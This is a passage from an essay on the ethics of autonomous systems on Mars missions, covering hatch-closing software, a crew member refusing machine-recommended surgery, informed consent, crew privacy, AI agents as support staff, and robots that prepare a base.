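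NASA's definition doesn't settle the choice, because it classes both the death of one person and the death of the whole crew as catastrophic events. A program that minimised the number of deaths would usually shut the hatch early, but for the two smaller holes that would be a mistake. With those holes, leaving the hatch open for another minute lowers the crew's pressure by at most 11 per cent and may give the astronaut time to get out. The software should sound the alarm and let the people there decide, but shut the hatch itself if the pressure falls to a set limit.

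With the 20-centimetre hole, nobody has time to decide. The software has to follow a rule that people chose before the flight, and the crew should have had a say in that rule because any of them could be the one inside.

Closing the hatch also becomes hard to reverse. With a 2-centimetre hole, the pressure in the sealed module falls by a tenth in under three minutes. The air in the safe module then presses on a hatch of 0.8 square metres with a force of about 8,000 newtons, the weight of some 800 kilograms on Earth. If the hatch opens towards the safe module, the crew can't pull it open until they let air through a valve to equalise the pressure. By then, an override button would work only if it also operated the valve.

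Alarms can also be false. In January 2015 the space station's systems indicated a leak of toxic ammonia in the American section. All six crew members moved to the Russian section and closed the hatch. Controllers on the ground found that there was no leak and traced the alarm to faulty computer equipment, and the crew returned the same day. Nobody had been left behind, so they lost only some working time. A crew on Mars would have to wait longer for controllers to tell them an alarm was false, or find the faulty equipment themselves.

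### A patient who refuses the machine's advice

Medical decisions usually allow more time, but it is harder to say who should make them. NASA assigns medical care during a mission to a team that includes flight surgeons on Earth and crew medical officers on board. On Mars, the officer may have to treat an emergency before a surgeon can reply, so software would have to provide some of the surgeon's knowledge. Tran, Pollock and colleagues (2025), in *Managing select medical emergencies during long-duration space missions*, call for research to improve crews' medical autonomy.

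Suppose an astronaut has severe abdominal pain. The medical system diagnoses appendicitis and recommends an operation. It estimates the risk of death at 3 per cent with surgery and 5 per cent with antibiotics alone (both figures are invented). The only person who could operate is a crewmate with limited training, and the patient chooses antibiotics.

The patient may well be right. If the system's figures came from hospitals on Earth, they would be a poor guide to an operation by a novice in a habitat, and that uncertainty could easily exceed the difference of two percentage points. The patient should also know what the system is designed to achieve, because if it gives weight to the mission, it may recommend whichever treatment gets the astronaut back to work sooner. NASA's human-rating list includes relevant requirements on the clarity of decision aids and on notifying users of the aids'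 limits.

The Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014) offers six principles for such questions: avoiding harm, providing benefit, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, respect for autonomy, fairness, and fidelity. Fidelity concerns what society owes people who take risks on its behalf. The report's committee chose principles that people with different moral theories could accept. It wrote them for setting health standards and selecting missions and crews, so applying them to a medical program goes beyond their original purpose.

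If the system's figures are right, the first three principles favour surgery. Respect for autonomy favours antibiotics, because that is the patient's own decision. Fairness requires that the patient's choice not put an unreasonable burden on the rest of the crew. Fidelity means that the patient is still owed care, during the mission and afterwards, whatever they choose. The principles don't produce one answer, and the committee did not intend them to work as a formula.

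On Earth, a competent adult may refuse an operation. The best argument for a different rule on Mars is that the crew depends on each member. In a crew of four, one serious illness removes a quarter of the workforce, and perhaps the only person who can fly the ascent vehicle. Astronauts also accept duties to one another that ordinary patients don't have.

Even so, the refusal should stand. Forced surgery would require crewmates to restrain and cut open someone they have to live with for another year, and it could kill the patient. The commander has milder options, such as keeping the patient off spacewalks and training someone else in their tasks. The case is different if a delirious patient tries to open an airlock or someone with a dangerous infection refuses to isolate. The space station's code lets the commander use physical restraint when immediate safety requires it, and a Mars commander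 would need a similar power. The medical system should not have this power, because being able to estimate a risk of 3 per cent does not give it authority over anyone.

### Consent before launch

Astronauts could settle some of these questions before they leave, by agreeing to a rule for closing hatches or saying which treatments they would refuse. According to *Recommendations for Ethics Responsibilities and Decision Framework*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2014 report, such agreement is valid only if the person is competent, decides voluntarily and understands enough about the consequences.

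Astronauts easily meet the first condition. The committee calls their agreement "informed decision making" instead of informed consent, because astronauts know far more about the risks than most patients do and share the mission's goals. The committee is less confident that they decide freely. Flights are rare, and after years of training an astronaut may feel pressured to accept whatever the mission requires. NASA's procedures at the time allowed the agency to remove someone from a mission for declining to take part in research. An astronaut who objected to the hatch rule might also fear being removed.

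Nobody can fully understand the risks, as informed consent requires, because some of them are unknown. An opinion essay credited to Bousdoukou (2024) suggests that informed consent may have reached its limit here. It compares the decision to signing a waiver before a bungee jump and to joining the first human trial of a treatment. It also notes that medics at some isolated Antarctic stations have been required to have their appendix removed before departure, and raises the possibility that a Mars mission could demand something similar. Such a requirement would prevent the dispute about surgery, but it would put pressure on the astronaut earlier.

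Software can change during a mission, a difficulty the 2014 committee did not discuss. Perseverance's team has changed the rover's software and limits several times since landing. If mission control changed the hatch rule when the crew was halfway to Mars, the astronauts could no longer choose to stay home. Their consent would be meaningful only if they could keep the old version. An urgent repair to a dangerous fault might justify an exception, but saving time would not.

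The 2014 committee also considered missions that can't meet NASA's health standards. It rejected loosening the standards or writing more permissive ones for long missions, leaving only exceptions for individual missions. It wanted NASA to get independent advice before granting an exception, because an agency whose job is to fly missions has a conflict of interest. The same argument applies when a developer claims its medical software is good enough to replace a surgeon's advice.

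### Privacy from Earth

A habitat that monitors its crew's safety also collects personal information about them. Carbon dioxide readings from the sleeping quarters could reveal who spends the night where. Medical sensors might detect a pregnancy, a heart problem or depression that an astronaut has told nobody about.

NASA requires crewed programmes to provide for private medical conferences, but these protect only what an astronaut says during the call. The 2014 committee noted that astronauts who worry about confidentiality may be less willing to supply data, since the results could affect their chances of flying again. It also wanted NASA to learn from each flight, which requires the same data. One option it mentions is a trusted broker who passes on useful information without revealing whose it is, but removing names would do little to hide anyone's identity in a crew of four.

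Software on Mars could share the practical consequences of a diagnosis without revealing the diagnosis itself. The commander needs to know that someone can't go outside for three days, but doesn't need to know why. The medical officer and the patient's surgeon on Earth would see the details, and engineers would see only what they need to check the air system. This would fail if the commander needed the diagnosis to judge a danger to the others, so the crew should agree beforehand who can open the record and that the patient will be told whenever someone does.

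### AI agents as crew support

A short appendix on artificial intelligence in the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) predicts that astronauts could use AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, to manage complex tasks as "a virtual team of support personnel". These tasks could include navigating, monitoring health, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and planning the mission. Large language models could run on computers at the base, so the crew would not have to wait for answers from Earth.

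Such agents could replace some of the specialists whom space station crews consult after a fault. According to the appendix, however, a machine-learning system may encounter conditions on Mars that were missing from its training data. This could lower its effective "technology readiness level", a standard measure of how mature a technology is. A system considered proven on Earth could therefore be partly experimental on Mars, even if its software hasn't changed.

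This fits badly with human-rating. Under Bayt's rules, NASA certifies a design for a class of missions and repeats the certification after a substantial change or when someone discovers a gap. An agent that adapts to Mars keeps changing, and the crew might discover a gap through an accident. Until the agent has a track record on Mars, it would be safer for it to diagnose faults and propose repairs for an astronaut to carry out. The appendix, which is barely two pages long and more a forecast than a plan, doesn't discuss who would be in charge of the agents, when the crew should overrule them or who would answer for their mistakes.

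### Robots that arrive first

Some machines would have to prepare for the crew's arrival with nobody on Mars to supervise them. NASA's 1997 reference mission, which Dorais and colleagues used for their schedule, would have landed a power plant and equipment for making rocket propellant from Martian air before the crew left Earth. In July 2025, JPL and AeroVironment presented Skyfall, a concept for six helicopters that would scout landing sites for astronauts.

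Private plans rely more on humanoid robots. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, announced in March 2025 that SpaceX's Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon and would start building one on Mars in about five to seven years. SpaceX does not appear to have published rules on what the robots could decide by themselves.

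The National Academies' appendix also describes the reverse order. Astronauts would train humanoid robots in tasks that nobody can simulate properly on Earth, and engineers on Earth would refine the resulting models and send them back. The robots would continue working after the crew left. A fault in their behaviour could come from the astronaut who demonstrated the task, the engineers who generated extra training data or the robot's own learning. This is closer than AutoNav to the responsibility gap Andreas Matthias described, so the mission would need to record who taught and approved each skill.

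If robots prepare the base, a team on Earth will have to decide from the robots' reports whether to launch the crew. An error could kill the astronauts, and the team can delay the decision, although missing one launch opportunity means waiting 26 months for the next. The team should therefore check each vital report against evidence that doesn't come from the same software. If a robot reports that a propellant tank is full, for example, the team could compare the tank's gauge reading with the amount of electricity the propellant plant has used and with a separate measurement of the tank's weight.
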